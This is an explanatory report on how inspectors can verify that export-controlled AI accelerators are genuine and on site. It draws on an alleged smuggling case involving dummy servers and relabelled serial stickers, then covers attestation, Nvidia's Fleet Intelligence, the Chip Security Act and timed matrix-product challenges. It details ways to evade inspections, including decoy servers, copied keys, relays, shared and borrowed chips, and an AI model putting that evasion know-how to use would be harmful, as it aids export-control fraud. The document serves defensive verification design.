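# Checking that a governed AI chip is genuine and not a decoy

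## How a decoy defeats an inventory check

Chip verification means confirming that an AI chip on a register is at its recorded site and has the computing power on record. Export rules for AI chips depend on it. So would any agreement between states to limit the computing power used for AI, since it would start from a list of who holds which chips. The operator, who holds the chips, may want to hide that some of them are gone. The inspector checks the chips, on site or over a network. A decoy is anything the operator leaves or presents in place of a recorded chip to pass the check.

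### The Supermicro-linked case

A criminal case in New York gives a detailed public account of decoys in use. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China without the export licences US law requires. The men are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers, and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) the company confirmed its link to the three men and said that it is not a defendant and that the alleged conduct broke its own policies.

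This is the prosecutors' account, and Liaw denies the charges. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a firm in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. The servers went through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the sales, and prosecutors put the value of servers diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 at no less than about $510 million.

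As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, managed access during the audits and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. KEYT, a Californian television station, reports from the same indictment that Sun allegedly supplied photos and videos of staged servers to an auditor who was off site at the time, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

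The staged servers were "dummies", non-working physical replicas. The Department of Justice says there were thousands and shows photographs of some of them in a rented warehouse, awaiting a company audit in August 2025. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are still with their declared buyer. Prosecutors allege that before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the dummies back into the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. According to the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. In their release, prosecutors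 call the December staging an attempt to pass the inspection and do not say whether the officer believed it.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and that Chang has not appeared in court. A later CBS News report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, also includes Liaw's denial. In it, a former law-enforcement official says the case began with the Commerce Department's own export investigators, before the FBI joined.

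A replica that does not work can pass an inspection only if inspectors check just the outside of the machine, such as its shape and the number on its sticker. Plugging it in and trying to use it would expose it. Servers in storage are likely to get only an external check, because nobody expects a boxed machine to be running.

### Accelerators, servers and serial numbers

An accelerator is a chip built to do many of the calculations in AI at once. Training or running a large AI model mostly means multiplying huge tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at the same time, far more than an ordinary processor. The three chip models in the indictment, Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images and later adapted to AI.

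An accelerator's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed, because data has to reach the arithmetic circuits quickly enough to keep them busy. That data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor in the same package. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have essentially the same processor, but in their common server versions the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data in and out of it about 40% faster. An inspector who tested only the arithmetic would struggle to tell them apart.

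Accelerators are installed in data-centre servers, and a typical AI server holds eight of them. Export rules apply to individual chips, but an inspector in a warehouse counts boxes, so an operator can hide eight missing accelerators with one dummy server. If each dummy in the New York case replaced an eight-chip server, a thousand dummies would have covered for eight thousand missing accelerators.

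A serial number is the maker's identifier for one particular item. The server has one on a sticker and usually also in its internal software. Each accelerator has its own, which a program running on the server can read. These numbers are used for repairs, warranties and stock-keeping, none of which requires them to be secret, and anyone who has seen one can repeat it.

Smugglers were reportedly defeating inventory checks well before the audits of 2025. In December 2024, The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its products had reached China over the previous year, and that Nvidia had asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Business Standard's *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up* carries Reuters' summary of that report. The checks were meant to verify that customers still had the servers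 they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Some customers had copied the serial numbers of their Supermicro servers and attached them to other servers they had access to. In some cases smugglers had also changed the serial numbers that the server's operating system displayed. Five people involved in smuggling claimed to have escaped detection in Supermicro's recent inspections.

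This is weak evidence of how widespread the practice is. Reuters was relaying another outlet's report, which relied on an unnamed person close to Supermicro for the copied numbers and on smugglers' boasts for the successful evasions. It is stronger evidence that the check is weak, because copying a public number takes no special skill and the New York prosecutors later alleged a similar method using stickers.

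The altered software numbers matter more than the copied stickers because they can also mislead an inspector who ignores the stickers. The operator owns the machines and controls what runs on them, so a serial number that passes through the operator's software is no more trustworthy than a sticker in the operator's warehouse. This holds even if the inspector has a program collect the numbers directly from the machines, perhaps over a network and for a whole data centre at once.

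A central register would not necessarily catch the duplicates either. It would flag a number found at two sites, but the diverted server is deliberately kept where the inspector never looks, so the inspector only ever finds the copy. A conflict would appear only if the stand-in server also had its own entry and the inspector checked both entries together.

### Challenges and nonces

A serial number doesn't prove that a chip is genuine because it is the same at every check, so a decoy can repeat it. To prevent this, security engineers use a challenge, in which the inspector sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the device must return an answer that depends on it. An answer recorded at an earlier check won't work because that check used a different number.

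In the form most useful for chips, the device holds a secret key, a long number that is supposed never to leave the hardware. The inspector holds a matching public key, which anybody may know. The exchange has four steps:

1. The inspector picks a nonce and sends it.
2. The device joins the nonce to a statement about its own identity and software.
3. The device signs the whole with its secret key, which means that it computes a second number from the statement and the key together.
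4. The inspector uses the public key to test the signature, a test that only a signature made with the matching secret key will pass, and confirms that the nonce is the one sent in step 1.

A signed statement of this kind is called an attestation. It protects against stored replies because a nonce of 128 random bits can take about 3.4 × 10³⁸ values. An operator who had saved a trillion old replies would have the right one with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷.

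The same idea works without cryptography. A photograph of a warehouse, such as those Sun allegedly supplied, might be an hour old or a month old. If the auditor had picked a random number that morning and asked for a photograph showing it on a card beside the servers, an old photograph would have failed the check, but a new photograph of the same dummies would have passed.

Attestation has a similar limit. A valid signature on a fresh nonce proves that something used the secret key after the inspector sent the nonce. The inspector cannot tell from the signature which building the key was in or how fast the attached processor runs.

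### The four claims behind a register entry

"The chip is there" is therefore too vague to test, so an inspector needs to establish four separate claims before accepting an entry in the register.

- Identity: this is the recorded chip.
- Capability: it can do what that model of chip does.
- Presence: the hardware that produces the answers is at the recorded site, and stays there between checks.
- One chip per record: the entry has a chip of its own, which stands for no other entry.

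Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a recorded H100 with a failed memory stack may sit in its proper rack and sign correctly. Its identity is not in doubt, but it lacks the capability of an H100. Memory can fail without anyone cheating, so a failed test does not prove diversion.

An operator can swap the recorded H100 for another H100 that is not on the register. The replacement will pass every test of speed and memory, because those tests check a chip's capability and not its identity. The site still has the computing power on its record, but the original chip is now in an unknown location, and the register shows it as accounted for and lists only one of the two chips.

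An inventory check can confirm that a working chip is present without confirming that each record has its own chip. Suppose the register lists two chips in a room, but the room holds only one working accelerator, and the operator sends it the queries meant for both. An inspector who queries the first entry in the morning and the second in the afternoon will get correct answers both times, from hardware that is in the room. If the inspector instead gave both entries a demanding task at the same moment, the single chip would have to do twice the work in the same time.

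The reverse also happens when an operator ships a hundred recorded accelerators to another country and keeps them all running there, each connected to the network and answering only for its own entry. Every identity is correct and there is one chip per record, but presence, the claim that matters for an export rule, fails for all hundred.

### Six kinds of decoy

The ways of faking an entry fall into six kinds, which differ in the claims they falsify.

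A decoy can be an empty shell that looks like the real hardware but does not compute. Prosecutors describe the dummies in the New York case as empty shells the size of a whole server. A decoy can also be a working chip of a less capable model that the operator presents as the recorded one.

A copied-key decoy signs with a secret key taken from the real chip. An inspector who checks only signatures cannot distinguish it from the original, whatever hardware it uses. Every attestation therefore depends on the key staying secret. A relay decoy works without a stolen key by forwarding the inspector's questions to the real chip elsewhere and returning that chip's answers, which are genuine but arrive somewhat late.

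The remaining two kinds involve real accelerators and no imitation. A shared chip is one chip that responds to checks for several recorded chips. A borrowed chip is one that the operator brings to the site only for the inspection.

| Decoy | Identity | Capability | Presence | One chip per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | False | False | False: no working chip on site | False: the entry has no chip |
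| Weaker chip | False | False | Holds, for the wrong chip | Holds |
| Copied-key decoy | False, despite a valid signature | Depends on the hardware behind the key | Holds, for the wrong device | Holds |
| Relay decoy | Holds | Holds, apart from the delay | False | Holds, unless several relays lead to one chip |
| Shared chip | False for all entries but one | Holds for one entry at a time | Holds if the chip is on site | False |
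| Borrowed chip | Holds if it is the recorded chip | Holds | False before and after the visit | Holds, unless the chip also serves another site |

By this measure, the empty shell is the weakest of the six decoys. All four claims are false for it, and any check that required a computation would expose it. Yet prosecutors describe thousands of them, meant for inspections that accepted a matching sticker as proof of identity and a full warehouse as proof of presence, and did not test capability.

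The borrowed chip is at the other extreme. It can satisfy every claim while the inspector is in the building, because it is real and present, but the inspector wrongly concludes that it is there the rest of the year. Suppose an operator has two sites with a thousand register entries each, but only a thousand accelerators in all. If the register lists only models and quantities, and the inspector visits one site on Monday and the other on Thursday, the operator can move the chips between visits and pass both inspections. If the register lists individual chips and the inspector records which ones were at the first site, the inspector can spot the repeats on Thursday. Checking identity therefore also helps establish that there is one chip per record, but only if the inspector compares results across sites.

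The six kinds of decoy can also be combined. For example, a weaker chip might hold a copied key, or several relay decoys might all connect to the same chip. An inspector therefore cannot rely on ruling out each kind separately, because a weaker chip that would fail on its own may pass if a faster machine elsewhere supplies its answers.

The table omits the permanent swap of a recorded chip for an equivalent unrecorded one. This swap would be hard to detect by performance, but it makes little economic sense because an operator who can obtain an unrecorded H100 could divert that one directly and leave the recorded chip alone. Decoys are profitable when they cost much less than the chip they release, or when they let one chip stand in for many.

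### The order of the checks

A sensible inspector starts with what is cheap and remote and moves towards what is costly and physical. Reading a signed identity takes a few messages over a network, so an inspector can ask every chip in a data centre, and ask again the next day. An empty shell drops out here, having no key to sign with. (The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software both belong to this remote end of the range.)

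The next check is a challenge workload, a computation with a known correct answer and a time limit that only the claimed chip should meet. It is meant to detect a weaker chip substituted for the claimed one. It is more disruptive, because the accelerator must pause its paid work to run it. The workload must test memory as well as arithmetic, because chips such as the H100 and H200 differ mainly in memory. Closer measurement may then reveal a fingerprint, a pattern that comes from the chip's design or small manufacturing differences and that copying the chip's key does not reproduce. The inspector compares the fingerprint with earlier measurements of the same chip or with a reference chip known to be genuine.

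A relay decoy passes on answers from the real chip, so fingerprints do not expose it. The inspector can instead measure how long each answer takes, because a signal needs time to travel to a distant chip and back. After that, someone has to inspect the chip in person, which requires travel, trained staff, access to a building the operator controls and perhaps hours of lost revenue from the machines. Few inspectors could do this for every chip, so they would open only a sample.

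This order has an advantage besides cost, which is that remote checks can come at any hour and without notice. A site visit usually gives the operator some warning, and the alleged work with the hair dryer took place between such a warning and the visit. A single remote check is weaker evidence than a visit, but remote checks are the only evidence available between visits, and a borrowed chip that has gone back to its owner cannot respond to them from the site.

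## Reading the chip's signed identity

In the first remote check, an accelerator signs a nonce with its secret key. The later remote checks depend on this, because a measured speed is of little use until the inspector knows which register entry the chip belongs to.

### From the nonce to the register

The maker prepares this check in the factory. It gives each accelerator a secret key of its own and issues a certificate, a short document stating that the matching public key belongs to a chip it made. The maker signs the certificate, usually through a chain: a closely guarded root key signs the certificates of intermediate keys, and those keys sign the certificates of the chips. The inspector then needs to know only the root's public key in advance. The check has seven steps:

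1. The inspector sends a nonce to the chip.
2. The chip measures its firmware, the low-level code that runs it, by computing a short number that would change if any part of the code changed.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements with its secret key and returns them with its certificate.
4. The inspector follows the signatures from the certificate up to the maker's root key and asks whether the maker has revoked any certificate in the chain.
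5. The inspector tests the chip's signature with the public key in the certificate and confirms that the nonce is the one from step 1.
6. The inspector compares the measurements with the maker's reference values for that firmware.
7. The inspector looks up the register and confirms that this public key is the one recorded for this entry.

Existing software treats many of these as separate conditions. NVIDIA FLARE's *Confidential Computing*, part of the manual for an Nvidia tool that trains models across several organisations, lists conditions including the chip's architecture, the certificate chain and the availability of measurements. It also includes a nonce for the revocation answer, because an operator could otherwise replay an answer from before the revocation.

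A check that stopped at step 6 would accept any genuine chip. Suppose the register lists chips A and B at one site and the operator has sold B. When the inspector queries B, the operator has A respond instead. Because A is a real accelerator, its certificate is authentic, its signature is valid and its firmware matches. The inspector can detect the substitution only by comparing the key with the register, which lists it as A's. A signed identity can therefore expose one chip being used to stand in for two, which a copied serial number would hide, but only if the register holds every chip's public key. The safest source for those keys is the maker's production records, since an operator who supplied the list could choose which keys to include.

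The inspector also has to trust the maker. In Nvidia's system, a remote service that Nvidia runs compares the evidence with the reference values. Another company can do the comparison instead. Intel, for example, offers a verifier that customers run themselves, but according to Intel's documentation, it still depends on Nvidia for the reference values and the certificate status. This dependence is probably tolerable for a US export rule, but rival states would find it harder to accept, because whoever controls the root key can certify a device as something it is not. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study for AI hardware whose use outsiders could verify, Petrie and Aarne (2025) want such hardware to be open source so that each side can look for backdoors.

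### Copied keys and relayed requests

According to Nvidia's page on its attestation tools, attestation proves cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. This holds only if the accelerator has the only copy of the secret key. Without that assumption, the inspector knows only that something with access to the key answered. The certificate links the key to a chip that left the factory as a certain model, but none of the seven steps tests what the chip can do or where it is.

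If an operator obtains a copy of the key, a device holding it passes all seven steps. Step 6 does not prevent this, because whoever holds the key can sign the measurements the inspector expects. The maker can revoke the certificate, but only after someone learns of the theft.

Nvidia's white paper on confidential computing, the technology behind its attestation, puts advanced physical attacks out of scope. Researchers have published physical attacks, including TEE.fail (2025), that defeat attestation on current server hardware. The exclusion matters more for inventory checks than for ordinary cloud computing, because the party suspected in an inventory check has the chips in its own building for years and gains directly from a stolen key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of hardware-security,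 machine-learning and policy researchers, concludes that such mechanisms will need robust protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

Having to extract keys one at a time limits how many missing accelerators an operator can hide. Each key covers one register entry, so hiding a thousand accelerators takes a thousand keys. If extracting one took a specialist a week, extracting them all would take about nineteen years of work. A software attack that ran on every chip at once would remove this limit, as would stealing a key higher up the maker's chain. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat non-invasive attacks, which could scale, separately from invasive ones. For checking past or present use, they consider it enough that a device shows signs of tampering, because an operator could not then open many devices unnoticed. Someone would still have to inspect the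 devices in person to find those signs.

A relay decoy also passes all seven steps, because it forwards each fresh nonce to the real chip, which signs it. Encrypting the connection between the chip and the inspector doesn't help, since a relay can forward messages without reading them. The only remaining sign of a relay is the delay it adds, so an inspector can time short exchanges to set an upper limit on how far away the real chip is.

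### Keeping the key with the accelerator

So far we have assumed that the key is part of the accelerator. The key could instead be in a security module, a small separate device that signs on the accelerator's behalf. This is attractive because modules can be added to accelerators already in use. But anyone who can separate the module from the accelerator could move the accelerator elsewhere and leave the module in place, without attacking the key. A rack of powered modules with no accelerators would still sign nonces correctly, from the right building and without delay.

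The flexHEG design (short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) includes a guarantee processor, which monitors how the accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware against physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne compare several places for the guarantee processor, including the main chip, where it would share a piece of silicon with the arithmetic circuits. An attacker would find it much harder to alter signals that never leave the chip. Diverting accelerators before they receive their guarantee processor would also be harder, because the factory makes both from the same mask, the template for the circuits.

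A key on the processor die has the same advantage for an inventory check. An operator who wants to leave the key behind must also leave the processor, which accounts for most of the accelerator's value. Otherwise, the operator must extract the key or relay the questions.

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a retrofitted part is easier to separate from the accelerator, so they propose retrofitting an enclosure around both. For an inventory check, the enclosure would have to show whether someone had opened it. For promises about future use, they want it to permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker can get at the keys. They also propose placing the guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path, for example by modifying the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to other machines. The processor could then detect whether an accelerator was working behind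 it, but it might not be able to tell the original from a similar one.

The main argument for separate modules is that they could be deployed sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of use for frontier AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. They call the design estimate rough, and the estimate for older chips depends on computing power continuing to grow at its recent rate. New circuits also can't be added to accelerators that are already installed, so an agreement that had to cover existing chips soon would need either retrofitted modules in good enclosures or whatever keys the chips already contain.

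### Signing the result of a computation

If an inspector checks a chip's identity in one exchange and its speed in another, the operator's server could pass the nonce to one device and the computation to a different one, and both checks would succeed. To prevent this, the inspector can have the chip sign the nonce, the result and the time together.

The inspector sends a nonce *n* and derives the computation from it, so that nobody can prepare the result in advance. The chip starts at time *t₁*, obtains the result *r* and finishes at *t₂*. It then signs all of them with its secret key *k*:

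*s* = Sign(*k*; *n*, *r*, *t₁*, *t₂*)

The inspector accepts the answer if the signature verifies against the recorded public key, *r* is correct for this *n*, and *t₂* − *t₁* is within the limit for the recorded model. The inspector also times the whole exchange independently, because a thief who had copied the key could sign false times.

This works only if the hardware that signs the result also computed it. If the chip will sign any number the operator's software supplies, a faster machine can compute *r*, and the signature is no evidence that the chip did the work. The firmware must therefore sign only results from the chip's own circuits, which makes the firmware check in step 6 essential. The evidence Nvidia describes for its own fleet checks concerns the chip's configuration, so a signed workload result would be an addition to it.

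The combined signature makes more difference to some decoys than to others:

| Decoy | Signature on the nonce alone | Signature on nonce, result and time |
|---|---|---|
| Empty shell | Stopped, because it has no key | Stopped |
| Weaker chip with only its own key | Stopped by the comparison with the register | Stopped |
| Weaker chip with a copied key | Passes | Stopped, unless a faster machine supplies the result |
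| Copied key with equally fast hardware | Passes | Passes |
| Security module left behind alone | Passes | Stopped, if the module signs only its own accelerator's results |
| Relay decoy | Passes | Passes, because the real chip does the work |
| Shared chip | Stopped, unless it also holds the other entries' keys | The same, and simultaneous tasks expose the shortage even then |
| Borrowed chip | Passes while it is on site | Passes while it is on site |

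A relay decoy can pass the timing test because the delay it adds is much shorter than the tolerance allowed for a long computation. Suppose the recorded chip model finishes in 60 seconds and the limit is 63. A chip half as fast needs 120 seconds and clearly fails. A relay to the real chip 5,000 kilometres away adds only about 0.05 seconds for the signal's round trip through optical fibre, well within the three-second tolerance. The same test can't allow for a genuine chip running slightly slow and also catch a relay, so catching a relay requires a separate test with a very short exchange.

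### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips that can answer a signed identity check, and it has a tool for running the check across many data centres. The tool was an optional service when Nvidia first described it in 2025, for customers who wanted to monitor their own GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose is to let neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

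Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to the same announcement. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues give the example of one developer using more than 100,000 H100s to train a frontier model.

According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, an agent (a small program on the customer's server) collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates held on the device. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. This is close to the exchange set out above, but Nvidia limits attestation to its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, which Fleet Intelligence monitors but does not attest, so only the B200, of the three models in the New York indictment, could give a signed identity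 through the tool. The figure of 100,000 therefore counts monitored chips, and the number that can sign may be much lower.

For the rest, the inspector depends on what the agent reports from a machine that the operator controls. Nvidia's *Usage*, a page of the agent's manual, says the customer can stop the agent or remove its enrolment. The customer may have a good reason to do either, such as taking a server out of service, but if the reports stop, an inspector would have to treat the check as unanswered and follow it up. The same page describes the "compute zone", which groups servers by site, as an optional label that the customer sets at enrolment. The label is useful for managing a fleet, but it is not evidence of where a server is.

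It is less clear how the tool will establish location in an audit. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses data from the server and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia specified neither the method nor a start date for the requirement. Delay measurements could provide evidence against relays if Nvidia tied them to signed answers, but Nvidia did not claim to do this in its announcement.

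Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record two other changes relevant to auditors. Version 1.5 lets customers request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature lets an auditor detect later edits to the report, but it doesn't make the underlying data more reliable. Version 1.3 fixed a fault that showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips, part of the Blackwell generation. Before the fix, an honest customer's inventory could have looked fraudulent, so an inspector who finds a duplicate should ask for signed identities before drawing conclusions.

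Nvidia also said that it will "continue" to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products are where they are allowed to be. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* lists these visits among the announced measures, but the word "continue" implies that Nvidia was already making them. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. When Nvidia first described the tool, Tom's Hardware reported that it only observes and that Nvidia could not use it to switch off smuggled chips.

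Some sellers may adopt it anyway to get export licences. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, who said his firm would install the tool if that helped its customers get approval.

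### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check through the Chip Security Act, which members introduced in May 2025. In early December 2026, Eastland, a journalist covering the negotiations, reported that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

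An earlier version shows what the bill's supporters had in mind. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, a discussion draft from August 2025, gave the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism that permits location verification" on covered chips before export. It would have had to rely on technology that was already feasible at enactment. Exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or suffered tampering. The draft accepted several kinds of mechanism:

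- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
- "ping-based" checks, in which a trusted server at a known place exchanges messages with the chip;
- other methods that Commerce judges able to verify location with significant confidence.

The draft did not require Commerce to mandate location hardware in the chip, or any mechanism that could interfere with how the chip works, such as a kill switch. Eastland says the bills changed little in the final negotiations and describes the December version as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. The final wording may still differ from the draft.

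Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, objected that the requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical talks that they could of course do it, according to Infobae. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on the memory of a politician who wants the bill to pass.

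Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. Nvidia requires customers to run a location tool and says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, so it can hardly maintain that tracking chips is impossible. The association's objection is stronger if "feasible" means reliable against an operator who is trying to cheat. Nvidia has shown that cooperative customers can report on large numbers of chips, but no comparable public trial has shown how the tool performs when a customer wants to hide something.

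The dispute matters less than it sounds because the draft's list of mechanisms includes site audits, which an exporter could have used to comply without any new technology. But the New York prosecutors allege that smugglers prepared dummy servers for just such visits. A law that accepts a site audit without specifying what the auditor must test would leave that weakness in place. Requiring a signed answer from every chip would at least rule out empty shells as decoys.

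The draft would have required Commerce, within two years of enactment, to assess possible improvements, including how easily an operator could tamper with them and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. Commerce would then have had up to two more years to require any improvements it identified.

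## Setting a computation that a weaker chip cannot finish in time

To catch a weaker chip that signs with a copied H100 key, the inspector sets a challenge workload with a time limit that only an H100 or a faster chip can meet. The operator must have no shortcut to the answer, and the inspector must be able to check the answer with little computation.

### A chain of matrix products

Matrix multiplication suits this purpose well. A matrix is a table of numbers. A chip computes each entry in the product of two matrices by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adding the results. If both matrices have *N* rows and *N* columns, the product has *N*² entries. Each entry takes *N* multiplications and about *N* additions, so the whole product takes about 2*N*³ operations.

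AI accelerators have special circuits for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. Nvidia lists the H100's ordinary circuits at 67 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second on numbers with a fractional part) in 32-bit arithmetic, and its Tensor Cores at about 989 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. A chip that multiplies matrices slowly is therefore slow at the work that export rules target.

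The challenge also uses a hash, a function that turns any amount of data into a short number that nobody can predict without computing it. It runs as follows:

1. The inspector sends a nonce and starts a clock. The chip hashes the nonce to get the first seed.
2. The chip expands the seed into two matrices of random-looking numbers, *A* and *B*, by a fixed public rule.
3. The chip computes the product *C* = *AB*.
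4. The chip hashes the seed together with *C*. The result is the seed for the next pair of matrices.
5. After 100 products, the chip returns the last hash, called the digest, and the inspector stops the clock.

The nonce prevents the operator from starting early. Because each product supplies the seed for the next pair of matrices, nobody can begin a product before finishing the previous one. The digest is only 32 bytes long, so sending it takes almost no time. A single wrong entry in any of the 100 products would change it.

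The hash must cover all of *C*. If the inspector asked only for *C* multiplied by a known column of numbers *r*, the operator could compute *Br* and then *A*(*Br*), which gives the same answer with a tiny fraction of the work. The matrices must also look random, since zeros or repeated patterns would allow other shortcuts. The chip must hash many pieces of *C* in parallel, because an ordinary hash reads its input in order and could take a second or more on a table this size, much longer than the multiplication.

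### Hash puzzles and delay functions

The hash puzzle, which Bitcoin uses, is an older way to make a computer prove that it has done work. The chip tries inputs until the hash of the nonce and an input falls below a target. The inspector can check that input by computing a single hash.

However, solving times depend on luck. Each attempt has the same small chance of success regardless of earlier failures, so the times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. A chip with a third of the recorded chip's speed would still beat the recorded chip's average time in about 28% of puzzles, and the recorded chip would take more than twice its average time in about 14%. The inspector therefore has to average over many puzzles. Monfared and colleagues recommend at least about 20, but with 20 puzzles the standard deviation of the average is still about 22% of the mean.

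The time needed to compute a sequential delay function varies much less. In a common version, the chip repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a very large number whose factors are secret. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra chips do not speed it up. A short proof lets the inspector check the answer quickly. However, the squaring runs on the chip's ordinary circuits and leaves the Tensor Cores idle.

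This matters for chips such as the H20, which Nvidia cut down from the H100's design to meet US export limits for China. The H20 has about two thirds of the H100's published speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but about 15% in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. A delay function would therefore make the H20 look much closer to an H100 than it is for AI work.

The matrix chain takes a steady amount of time, like a delay function, because the amount of work is fixed, and it tests the right circuits. A designer loses some of that advantage by putting the products inside a lottery, in which the chip keeps computing products until one has a low enough hash. The matrix puzzle that Monfared and colleagues tried on an H100 worked this way, so its solving times were random again. Its seeds also did not depend on earlier products, so several chips could have worked on different products at once.

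### A worked example with an H100

Suppose each matrix has 32,768 rows and columns. One product takes 2 × 32,768³ operations, or about 7.0 × 10¹³, and a chain of 100 takes about 7.0 × 10¹⁵.

To turn this into a time, the inspector needs the chip's peak rate. Nvidia's main figure for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, but an asterisk marks it as the rate with sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern. A footnote in an earlier H100 data sheet, Nvidia (2024), gives half the rate without sparsity. Random matrices do not have those zeros, so the right figure is the "dense" rate of about 989 teraFLOP/s. An inspector who used 1,979 would expect the chain to take 3.6 seconds, and every genuine H100 would fail the test.

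The dense rate also follows from the chip's design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) multiplies the H100's 132 processing blocks by the 4,096 operations each can do per clock tick and by 1.83 billion ticks per second, which gives 989.4 teraFLOP/s.

Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, the H100's predecessor, lists 312 teraFLOP/s dense and 624 with sparsity. The H20's figure is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* took 148 teraFLOP/s from a reseller's listing, and another Tom's Hardware article labels the same number as dense. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 2,250 teraFLOP/s for the newer B200.

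No chip sustains its peak rate for long. Nvidia notes that the A100's peak rates assume the boost clock, the speed the chip reaches when it has power and cooling to spare. The table therefore also shows times at 70% of peak, a rough assumption that an inspector would replace with measurements.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit rate (teraFLOP/s) | 100 products at peak | 100 products at 70% of peak | Chips needed to finish in 12 s at 70% |
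|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | about 2,250 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 1 |
| H100 | 989 | 7.1 s | 10.2 s | 1 |
| A100 | 312 | 22.6 s | 32.2 s | 3 |
| H20 | 148 | 47.5 s | 67.9 s | 6 |

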